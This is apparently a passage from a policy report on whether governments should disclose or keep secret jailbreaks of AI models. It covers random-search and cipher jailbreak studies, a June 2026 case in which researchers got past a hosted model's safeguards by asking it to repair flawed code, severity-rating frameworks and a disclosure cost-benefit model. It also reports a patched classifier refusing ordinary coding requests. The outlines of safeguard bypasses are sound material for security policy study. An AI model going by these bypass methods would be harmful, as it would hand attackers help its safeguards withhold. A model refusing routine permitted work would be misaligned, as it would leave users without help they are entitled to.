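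The expert's results also give a minimum for transfer between models. Of the same 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have worked on both, though perhaps in different subjects. That is at least half of those that worked on Gemini, and the expert had not adjusted the list to either model. A rival who studied only Grok would therefore have found many jailbreaks that also worked on Gemini.

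Timm and colleagues argue that expert and random search find the same weak points. Across the ten pairs of model and subject, random combinations nearly always did well on the same pairs as the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it may seem, because both searches used the same 67 techniques, and a model with weak safeguards on explosives will be easier to break on that subject by almost any method. The expert concentrated on a few techniques that raised the success rate. A second expert independently choosing the same few would be real evidence of convergence, but only one expert took part.

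The test also gives some idea of how long weaknesses last. Timm and colleagues reworded the techniques because they expected developers to have blocked widely circulated prompts, and the techniques often still worked. The expert had ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but had a similar number or more on Grok 4.5 in each of the other four subjects. Recent Grok models also largely resist the private dataset prompt from September 2025, which had worked very reliably on Grok 4, but anyone willing to try a few dozen combinations can expect to find a replacement.

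No attacks succeeded in 1,000 random draws against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the true share that work could still be up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. For these two models, cheap searches of public techniques are unlikely to find a rival's jailbreak quickly, but more patient and better-equipped rivals might still find it.

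### Nineteen ciphers out of 28

Zhu and colleagues also collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, from government testers in Britain and the United States, and from published papers. Nineteen use a cipher, where the attacker encodes the question and has the model encode its answer. The other nine use role play, injected instructions or strings of characters found by automatic search. Since the jailbreaks come from people in different organisations, the high share of ciphers might mean that many of these people had the same idea independently.

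The way Zhu and colleagues chose the 28 could also have produced this pattern. They wanted a broad range of realistic techniques, so the set is not a random sample of what people found. Every jailbreak had to work as a fixed template that a program can apply to any question. This requirement suits ciphers but excludes rewording each question by hand, a favourite in the first bounty. Zhu and colleagues were also studying whether complicated jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and ciphers are an obvious choice for such a study. They don't break the 19 down by source, so readers can't check whether bounty hunters and government testers favoured ciphers equally.

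Even if the convergence is real, the defence may have caused it. A classifier that scans for dangerous content gives every attacker a reason to make that content unreadable to it, which would lead a rival and the government's testers to the same family of jailbreaks independently.

Whether the 19 count as one discovery again depends on what a patch can stop. Zhu and colleagues tested the 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest biology classifier. Most of them, ciphers included, almost never got through, but a few complex ciphers still did. One got between 52% and 92% of its questions past the classifier, depending on the model, but it also cut the model's accuracy on science tests by about a third. For most of these ciphers, a single defence stops different finders' versions, as it would with exact rediscovery, and the few that still get through are equivalent discoveries.

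That loss of accuracy matters for equivalent discovery because a second jailbreak is a full substitute only if its answers are as good. The loss shrinks in more capable models. Averaged over the jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. The questions were multiple choice, and accuracy fell more on tasks that need more reasoning. In a preliminary trial where the model had to complete a longer task by itself, the average loss was 40%. But on straightforward questions, a rival with a clumsier jailbreak than the government's can now get almost the same answers from the strongest models.

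## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government learned of a jailbreak in a model that was already on public sale. It restricted who could use the model, rather than deciding whether to tell the developer or keep quiet, as it would have in an equities review. The developer then withdrew the model from everyone for 19 days while it built a fix and negotiated.

### From release to return

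Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguard classifiers. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

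Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside investor, found a way past the safeguards and reported it to the government. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says they reported it to the Commerce Department on 12 June, before telling Anthropic. Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5* says Amazon called officials the night before and told them it had reached parts of Mythos that threaten national security. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also met White House officials, and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

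At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

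The government has said little in public about its reasons. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. *Fable 5 is back* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls. If Sacks is right, the government stepped in because a developer would not patch its model, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the company had barely learned what to patch. The order also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards to get past, so officials were probably worried about the underlying model's abilities as well as Amazon's technique.

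*Fable's return and fallout* reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" and let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" the model.

### What the researchers got from the model

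Nobody seems to have published Amazon's report. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, according to Fortune (2026). On her blog, quoted by Willison (2026), she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems, the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. Such a script can be a step towards an exploit, because one way to check that a flaw is gone is to try to exploit it. Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

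Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, none of which needed Mythos.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and published them to explain why its product was safe to sell again, but many security specialists took a similar view. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter arguing that other leading models had the same problem. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatures on the first Sunday, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) nearly 150 two days later. Most signatories presumably relied on what Anthropic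 and Moussouris had said about the report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the jailbreak minor at most, while admitting that it knew very little about the specifics.

According to Anthropic, weaker models could find every flaw in Amazon's report, so none of the flaws was hard enough to show what Fable 5 could do that those models could not. The report did show that the safeguards let a certain kind of request through. If someone had made the same kind of request about code with a deeply hidden, unknown flaw, Fable 5 might have given an answer that no other model could, or the classifiers might have blocked it. Officials needed to know which would happen, but the published accounts don't show which. Amazon's reported claim about reaching dangerous parts of Mythos would be serious if other evidence supported it, but none has become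 public.

### The new classifier as a patch

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

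The 99% is Anthropic's figure, and the company doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much they varied. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) credits CAISI with verifying the 99%, but that claim does not appear in Anthropic's own post. A classifier that targets a behaviour should stop more than one wording of the request, so this one probably patches at least part of an attack family. Nobody has published an adaptive attack on the classifier, which would show how much of the family it blocks.

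The case is a rare example of a jailbreak repair with public dates. The controls lasted 18 days, and the classifier was ready by the time they ended. Training it may have taken much less time, since negotiations and government testing also took place during those days.

The repair had a cost. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Its published rules for the classifiers explain why this was hard to avoid. Anthropic divides security work into four categories:

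- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.
- Lower-risk work, including finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow much of this but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
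- Benign work, including debugging and fixing simple or known flaws, which the classifiers are not meant to block.

Amazon's request looked benign, but a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so asking for a repair can also reveal the flaw to the user. A classifier can't tell from the wording whether the user wants to fix the flaw or only to find it. It has to judge how hard the flaw is to find or what the user will do with the answer, and when it is unsure it has to refuse some ordinary repairs. These refusals affect far more customers than a filter on nerve agents does, because fixing code is one of the main uses of Fable 5. Even a request for recent papers on jailbreaks set off a classifier and switched the conversation to Opus 4.8, according to Resilient Cyber.

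In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. A blocked user may therefore still get the same flaws from Opus 4.8, the replacement, unless its own safeguards prevent it. So the patch makes most sense as protection against harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find, and Amazon's report is not known to contain any.

### Whether someone else would have found it

Anthropic's tests of weaker models concern the value of what the jailbreak produced. Some of the software flaws were already in the public catalogue, so other people could certainly find those again, and the planted ones exist in no real product. The tests therefore don't help an official estimate how likely someone else was to find the way past Fable 5's safeguards.

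Other users were probably very likely to find the jailbreak. Moussouris found the technique easy, and programmers often ask AI models to repair code, so some would have come across it without trying to bypass any safeguards. Amazon reported it within three days of the model's release. Nobody else has said they found it in those three days, but a user who simply got working code back would have had no reason to report it.

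It is odd, then, that thousands of hours of testing before the launch did not lead Anthropic to block it. The testers may have missed it, or seen it and not thought of it as a jailbreak. Fortune quotes Moussouris herself as saying that it is "not a guardrail bypass" but the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. If testers shared that view, a developer's records would contain no earlier discovery even if several people had found it.

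Kimi K2.7, an open model, could find the flaws in the report, so a rival who wanted only those flaws didn't need a jailbreak. Getting everything Mythos can do required a much broader jailbreak than this one. Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5 with unusual characters and fictional framing. Resilient Cyber treats that claim as an allegation, and in July Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

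### Could a developer remove every jailbreak?

Anthropic does not claim that the new classifier rules out other jailbreaks. It says that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and on the day of the suspension it predicted that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Losing its main product over a jailbreak gave Anthropic an obvious interest in people believing that jailbreaks are inevitable, but it had said much the same when it launched Fable 5, before the dispute began.

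Independent specialists largely agree. Resilient Cyber calls jailbreaks a permanent feature of AI systems, comparable to the software flaws that the security industry has learned to manage without expecting to eliminate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers can usually fix a known jailbreak, but researchers keep finding new ones.

There is also a claimed proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology produced it in June 2026 by extending the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Resilient Cyber explains that finite rules can't cover the infinitely many ways to phrase a request. That can't be the whole argument, because a single rule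 that blocks every message would cover them all, so the proof must also depend on the system remaining useful. As described, it shows only that some successful prompt exists. An attacker still has to find it and get an answer worth having.

In its dispute with the government, Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, and every model has narrow jailbreaks, then developers would have to stop releasing new models. This follows only if officials would treat all models alike. They could, without contradiction, tolerate a narrow jailbreak in a weak model and object to the same one in a model with Mythos's abilities, but they would then need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

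### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of such a method, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The method, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers rate a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

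| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

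A jailbreak that provides no capability gain scores CJS-0, and no further scoring is done. Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's jailbreak seems to belong at that level, regardless of how easy it was to find.

A jailbreak's score can change over time, as the example of Log4Shell shows. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool inside a huge number of Java programs, became public in December 2021. Anthropic gives a serious rating to a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The same finding today would add no capability, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A score can therefore fall because attackers have other ways to get the same result, even if the model does the same thing and the developer has repaired nothing.

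The scale includes both assumptions behind an equities review. Discoverability covers the chance of rediscovery, but the draft mixes how hard a jailbreak is to find with how well its finder keeps it secret. As a result, a jailbreak that is easy to find but described in a confidential report, like Amazon's, fits the descriptions of both the lowest and highest scores. The scale also leaves out one form of equivalent discovery, in which an attacker gets the same result from the same model with a different jailbreak. It compares a jailbreak only with other tools and other models.

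After the scores are added up, reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that no near-term mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Anthropic thus expects that some jailbreaks will not get a quick fix like the one for Fable 5, and it would treat those as more urgent.

### Criticism and the industry version

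Resilient Cyber welcomed the scale but expects it to have the same problems as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CISA has stopped basing federal repair requirements on CVSS scores, which don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak score would have a similar gap, because the same technique does far more damage on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot.

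Resilient Cyber also objects to developers owning the standard by which others judge their models, and would prefer it merged into a scoring project at OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but point out that a developer who grades its own jailbreaks has a reason to grade them low. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 illustrates the problem even if its tests were sound, because Anthropic itself reported that the jailbreak gave no capability gain and stood to benefit most from that finding.

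In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to it, though the site could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new version. The forum's framework has nearly the same four axes as the draft, each scored from zero to three, and its baseline also moves as other tools improve. A capability gain of three means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards. A zero means that the developer should still deal with the jailbreak, but through its ordinary policies.

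Jailbreaks now get the lowest score for ease of discovery if finding them takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, a finder keeping quiet about a jailbreak no longer affects its score, which would remove the ambiguity in Anthropic's draft. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

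## How the differences change the choice between disclosing and keeping secret

A severity rating helps a developer decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak. A government that finds a jailbreak must first decide whether to report it. To do so, it has to consider repair, rediscovery and equivalent attacks, and the simplest way to combine these factors is to multiply them.

### A model with invented numbers

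The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a government has found a weakness and is thinking about the next year. The harm that disclosure would prevent is

*r* × *H* × *c* × *e* × *u*

Here *r* is the chance that a hostile party finds or steals the weakness during the year, and *H* is the harm it would then do. The fix reaches a share *c* of the copies in use and stops a share *e* of the attacks on those copies. The last factor, *u*, is the chance that the attacker has no equivalent attack to use instead. Disclosure prevents no harm if any of these factors is zero.

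Disclosure can also do harm, because reports leak and attackers study patches. Let *s* be the chance that disclosure gives the weakness to a hostile party who would not otherwise have had it. That party can only attack what the fix leaves open, so the expected extra harm is

*s* × *H* × (1 − *c* × *e*) × *u*

The government should disclose if the harm prevented, minus the extra harm, is greater than *V*, the value of keeping the weakness for its own use. In the table, *H* is 100 points and *V* is 3 points in every case, so only the other inputs differ.

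| | Software zero-day | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Adversarial input against a fielded recognition system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rediscovery, *r* | 13% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Copies the fix reaches, *c* | 80% | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| Effectiveness of the fix, *e* | 100% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| No equivalent attack, *u* | 70% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that disclosure spreads it, *s* | 20% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
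| Harm prevented | 7.3 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extra harm from spreading | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Net benefit of disclosure | 4.5 | 8.9 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Result | Disclose | Disclose | Keep | Keep |

For the software flaw, the result depends on the chance of rediscovery. The 13% is close to what Herr and colleagues found for reported bugs. With the 5.7% that Ablon and Bogart found for a private stock of exploits, the net benefit falls to 0.4 and the government keeps the flaw. The break-even point is a little over 10%, between the two published figures, so the decision in a case like this one can depend on which side of the old argument about rediscovery rates is right. Slow installation can also change the decision, since disclosure would do slightly more harm than good if the patch reached only 60% of machines.

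For the hosted model, the result depends mainly on how many attackers lack an equivalent attack. If only 5% lacked one, the net benefit of reporting would be 2.2, which is less than the jailbreak's value to the government (*V* = 3), so the government would keep it. If 70% lacked one, the net benefit would be 31 and the government would report it. Timm and colleagues found both easily jailbroken and hard-to-jailbreak models on sale in July 2026. Reporting a jailbreak therefore does the most good when the model is otherwise hard to break. But where jailbreaks are plentiful, the government can also replace its own for a few hundred dollars, so *V* should be close to zero instead of 3, and the government loses almost nothing by reporting.

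The open-weight case differs from the hosted one in only one input, the share of copies that the fix reaches. That share would have to rise from 5% to about 40% before disclosure was worth it. Companies that run an open-weight model as a service might well update, but the copies that matter are the ones attackers use. In practice, the choice between disclosure and secrecy makes little difference, because someone who can remove the safeguards by further training hardly needs a jailbreak.

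Disclosure scores poorly for the recognition system mainly because the remedy is weak. The 50% and 40% figures assume that the manufacturer retrains the network and installs it slowly. Suppose the government instead warns the operators privately, and they add a second sensor of a different type or stop relying on the system where an attack is likely. If this reaches 90% of the systems, stops 80% of the attacks and lowers the chance of a leak to 2%, the net benefit of disclosure rises from −3.0 to 3.3, mostly because the remedy is better. The calculation then favors disclosure, but only to the operators.

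The model's inputs affect each other, but it treats them as independent. For example, a broader fix stops more versions of the attack and so leaves fewer equivalent attacks. A reviewer also has to count each variant only once, either as a rediscovery that the fix misses or as an equivalent attack. The model also leaves out the fix's side effects. Claude Fable 5, for example, began to refuse some ordinary coding requests after its repair.

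### If someone else's attack would be caught anyway

A further complication for hosted models is that fast patching can be a reason to delay disclosure, according to *The U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Caulfield, Ioannidis and Pym, 2017). The paper treats the government's choice as one of timing. Benefits and harms build up while a flaw stays secret, and the best time to disclose is when further secrecy starts to do more harm than good. If the vendor can repair the product quickly once somebody else finds the flaw, the government risks less by keeping it secret.

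This argument applies better to hosted models than to most software, because the speed that makes a fix effective also makes it less urgent to request one in advance. If the developer would notice a rival using the jailbreak and block it early enough to prevent nine-tenths of the harm, disclosing it in advance would prevent only 0.9 points of harm instead of 9.0, and the government would keep the jailbreak secret.

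This depends on somebody noticing the misuse. Caulfield and colleagues quote a press account of what the NSA did after it discovered that outsiders had its tools. The agency tuned its sensors to detect others using them, saw no sign of this on American or allied systems, and did not feel obliged to warn the manufacturers at once. With a hosted model, the best place to look for misuse is the developer's own logs. To have the developer search them, officials would have to describe the jailbreak, which amounts to disclosing it. And if a single answer can do serious damage, as Peng and colleagues warn, even a quick response to the first misuse comes too late.

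### The case for secrecy when there is no fix

Some officials hold that telling people about a weakness nobody can repair only helps attackers. The model gives this a precise form. Suppose the government has no use for the weakness, so that *V* is zero, and write *x* for *c* × *e*, the share of attacks that the fix stops overall. Disclosure then reduces total harm only if

*r* / *s* > (1 − *x*) / *x*

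The size of the harm and the number of equivalent attacks drop out, since they affect both sides equally.

| Share of attacks the fix stops | How likely rediscovery has to be, compared with a spread through disclosure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 times |
| 50% | Equally likely |
| 20% | 4 times |
| 5% | 19 times |

If a fix is nearly complete, disclosure is the better choice even when a leak is much more likely than rediscovery. If the fix stops only one attack in twenty, rediscovery has to be at least nineteen times as likely as a leak to justify disclosure, and few officials could be confident of that.

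Britain has made something like this its policy. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, has its own equities process. According to the Guernsey news site Bailiwick Express, GCHQ may keep a flaw secret if it has an intelligence need it can't meet another way, if the flaw can't be fixed, if the vendor no longer supports the product, or if the product's design is too poor for it ever to be secure. GCHQ must review each decision within a year. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has overseen the process on a statutory basis since December 2022. *The Equities Process*, published by the Commissioner's office, gives the test as whether keeping the flaw secret has a "clear and overriding national security benefit".

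Read literally, those factors could apply to almost every neural network. They combine two arguments. If no fix exists, *e* is zero. If the product is too flawed to secure, a fix may work perfectly and still achieve nothing because the attacker will use another flaw, so *u* is close to zero. Either way, disclosure prevents little harm. Neither argument shows that keeping the flaw secret has any value, which the Commissioner's test seems to require.

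Caulfield and colleagues accept that a flaw that nobody could ever patch or mitigate would justify a long delay before disclosure, but they think such flaws are rare. Their example is a flaw in an old Android phone that no longer gets updates. Disclosure helps the owner only if it persuades them to buy a new phone, but it can protect newer phones that share the same code. Similarly, a developer who learns of a weakness in a model it can't withdraw may be able to train the next model differently.

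### The case for disclosing without a patch

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, makes the fullest argument on the other side. Lohn and Hoffman object to the British rule because it could leave users of AI systems unaware of the risks they are taking. They say people now keep software flaws secret when no patch is possible, when few users would receive the patch, or when the product already has other known flaws that nobody has fixed. These situations correspond to low values of *e*, *c* and *u* in the model, respectively, and Lohn and Hoffman expect all three to be common in AI.

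They propose that disclosure should aim to reduce risk, not only to produce a patch. Reporting an unpatchable flaw is then still worthwhile, because users can do a good deal to reduce risk without the vendor. They can add independent sensors, process inputs before the model sees them, or make training data harder to tamper with. The owner of a phone can turn off face recognition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adds that a vendor may respond to a flaw by redefining what the model is for, and that users who learn of a bias need to change how they use the model. All of these measures raise *c* or *e* without changing the network's parameters.

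Lohn and Hoffman are pessimistic about patches, and cite as evidence the winning entry in a competition to defend image classifiers. The defended classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, and attackers still fooled it more than half the time. Some defences also make another attack easier. One that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture may help them make a tank appear where there is none. In such cases, Lohn and Hoffman say, it may be best to ignore the patch. Users need to know about both risks to decide which to take.

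Dark Reading's *The Critical Difference Between Vulnerabilities Equities & Threat Equities* argues against keeping a problem secret on the assumption that it is hard to fix, and says a third party shouldn't make that judgement for the people who build the system. This seems especially right for language models. Officials might well have called the attacks that got past Anthropic's first pair of classifiers unfixable, but Anthropic dealt with them by redesigning the classifier.

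The 2026 RAND report supports the same approach in more detail. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend treating certain AI vulnerabilities as "structural risks rather than patchable bugs" and managing them with limits on what a system may do, monitoring, and other controls that reduce a risk without removing it. They also want security tests to account for attacks that may work only some of the time. For an equities review, this means that *e* will rarely be 0 or 1, and that asking only whether a patch exists is too narrow.

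### Objections to the CSET and RAND reports

Lohn and Hoffman wrote in March 2022, before ChatGPT, and their advice about sharing working attacks does not suit today's chatbots well. They recommend that anyone disclosing a weakness include a demonstration of the attack, so that users can test their own models, which may differ slightly. They consider this fairly safe because attacks on AI are unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher fails if the recognition system identifies the launcher in even one frame, such as one taken from a badly shaded angle. A universal jailbreak is by definition much more dependable, and anyone with an account can type it in.

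The advice holds up better for physical systems. But *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that academic attacks of this kind often ignore operational conditions and may fail in real ones, and that breaking into the surrounding computers is often more practical. Cattell and colleagues mention that US Marines got past one recognition model with a simple trick. Both points suggest that *u* may be lower than the 50% in the table. They also lower *V*, because an attack that fails in poor light is not worth much to the government either. A demonstration can also mislead the users it is meant to help, because if it fails on a user's own version of the model, the user may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

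CSET also expected responsibility to move from vendors to users, but for hosted models it has mostly stayed with the developer. A person who chats with a hosted model can't retrain it or put a new filter in front of it. A business that builds a product on the model can do more, such as requiring a human to approve the model's actions, so a warning could still be useful to the business.

A more basic difficulty is that people learn nothing new from general warnings. Anyone who follows the subject knows that chatbots have jailbreaks and that image recognisers misread altered pictures, and RAND has published its list of 31 classes. If a government announced only that a model has a jailbreak, a hospital could not act on it. To be useful, a warning must specify which tasks the attack affects and how much help the model gives, but each of these details makes the attack easier for others to find.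 Warning a few operators privately reduces this problem. This is practical when the operator is an army or a car maker, but not when unknown people have downloaded an open-weight model.

The word "structural" fairly describes a class of weaknesses, but a developer could use it to excuse inaction on a particular one, and a government could use it to justify secrecy. The random search by Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others, so developers evidently have a lot of control over how exposed a model is.

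Disclosure can also lead to a decision to limit or withdraw a system, which doesn't require a patch. The US government's order of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from every user within a day, which in the model would make both *c* and *e* equal to 1. Legitimate users also lost the product, over a jailbreak that may have given attackers nothing new. Withdrawal makes most sense where the possible harm is very large or where users have a good alternative. Officials can consider withdrawal only if someone has told them about the weakness, and the agency that knows about it may not be the one that regulates the product.

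### How long a secret weakness keeps its value

A software exploit usually becomes useless because somebody else finds the flaw and the vendor patches it. If nobody can patch a weakness, it stays useful even after others find it. Two rivals who both know that a recognition system misreads a certain pattern can both keep using that pattern. The White House described secrecy under the VEP as a temporary restriction, but an unpatchable weakness may stay useful to an agency indefinitely. This makes *V* larger and gives the agency a stronger reason to keep the weakness secret.

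A jailbreak's value can end suddenly, though, when the owner replaces the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer releases a new version every six months, and each version has an even chance of stopping a given jailbreak. Jailbreaks would then last a year on average, compared with 6.9 years for the exploits in RAND's 2017 study. Half would fail at the first replacement, but one in sixteen would still work after two years. Real updates also stop some jailbreaks and leave others working. After the update to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's expert had no universal jailbreaks left for biology but plenty for other subjects. Alhajjar and colleagues also warn that weaknesses can persist from one version of a model to the next.

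An agency that keeps a jailbreak of a hosted model secret may not know when it stops working. Cattell and colleagues note that users of hosted models usually can't tell which version they are using. The agency can check only by trying the jailbreak, and every attempt sends it to the developer's servers, where monitoring may detect it. Software exploits and attacks on downloaded models can be tested privately on the agency's own computers, and downloaded models change only if their owners change them. Secret weaknesses may therefore last longest in open-weight models that a foreign service has built into its own systems, while jailbreaks of hosted chatbots are probably the least durable.

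An unfixable weakness is also more dangerous to keep. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch in March, presumably after a warning from the agency. Criminals still used the exploit in the WannaCry attack on hospitals and businesses around the world, but everyone who had installed the patch was safe. The NSA could keep the flaw for years partly because it could still arrange a repair if something went wrong. If an adversarial input against a fielded weapon or car leaked, a warning would come too late for the operators to add a sensor or retrain the network. A government that keeps such a weakness while its own side uses similar systems is relying on the secret never getting out.

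### Who receives the report

Disclosure helps only if the recipient acts on the report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses. Among model developers, 8% lacked a channel. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports about them. Four out of five policies that mentioned adversarial examples accepted reports about them, but too few policies mentioned them for that share to mean much.

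The companies' reasons for excluding AI weaknesses follow the same two arguments as GCHQ's policy. Google says in its policy that "fully mitigating" jailbreaks may be infeasible and that they affect only the user's own session. OpenAI says some problems "cannot be fixed directly". Others say that they can't reproduce the problem or that it does no measurable damage. The argument about the user's own session makes sense if the worry is that one customer will attack another, but it doesn't cover the danger that a user will get the model's help to attack somebody else.

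By August 2026, the situation had improved only in places. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, although Piao and colleagues had counted Google and Meta among the vendors that most actively encourage reports about AI. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* also excludes jailbreaks and sends them to separate channels. The best recent example of improvement is Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the government's order. Anyone can report to it without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

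Because jailbreaks transfer between models, a report to one company may leave others exposed. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Shayne Longpre, who led a proposal by more than 30 researchers, says people share some jailbreaks with only one developer even though the flaws might affect many. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for developers to tell each other about serious risks and how to reduce them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members to do so. They want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

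A slow or indifferent recipient can reverse the result of an equities review. In the hosted case, if the developer acted on only three reports in ten, the net benefit of disclosure would fall from 8.9 to 2.0, and the government would do better to keep the jailbreak secret. A government can usually get more attention from a developer than a lone researcher can. But an open-weight model may have thousands of operators whom nobody has listed, and for their copies the developer can only pass the warning on.
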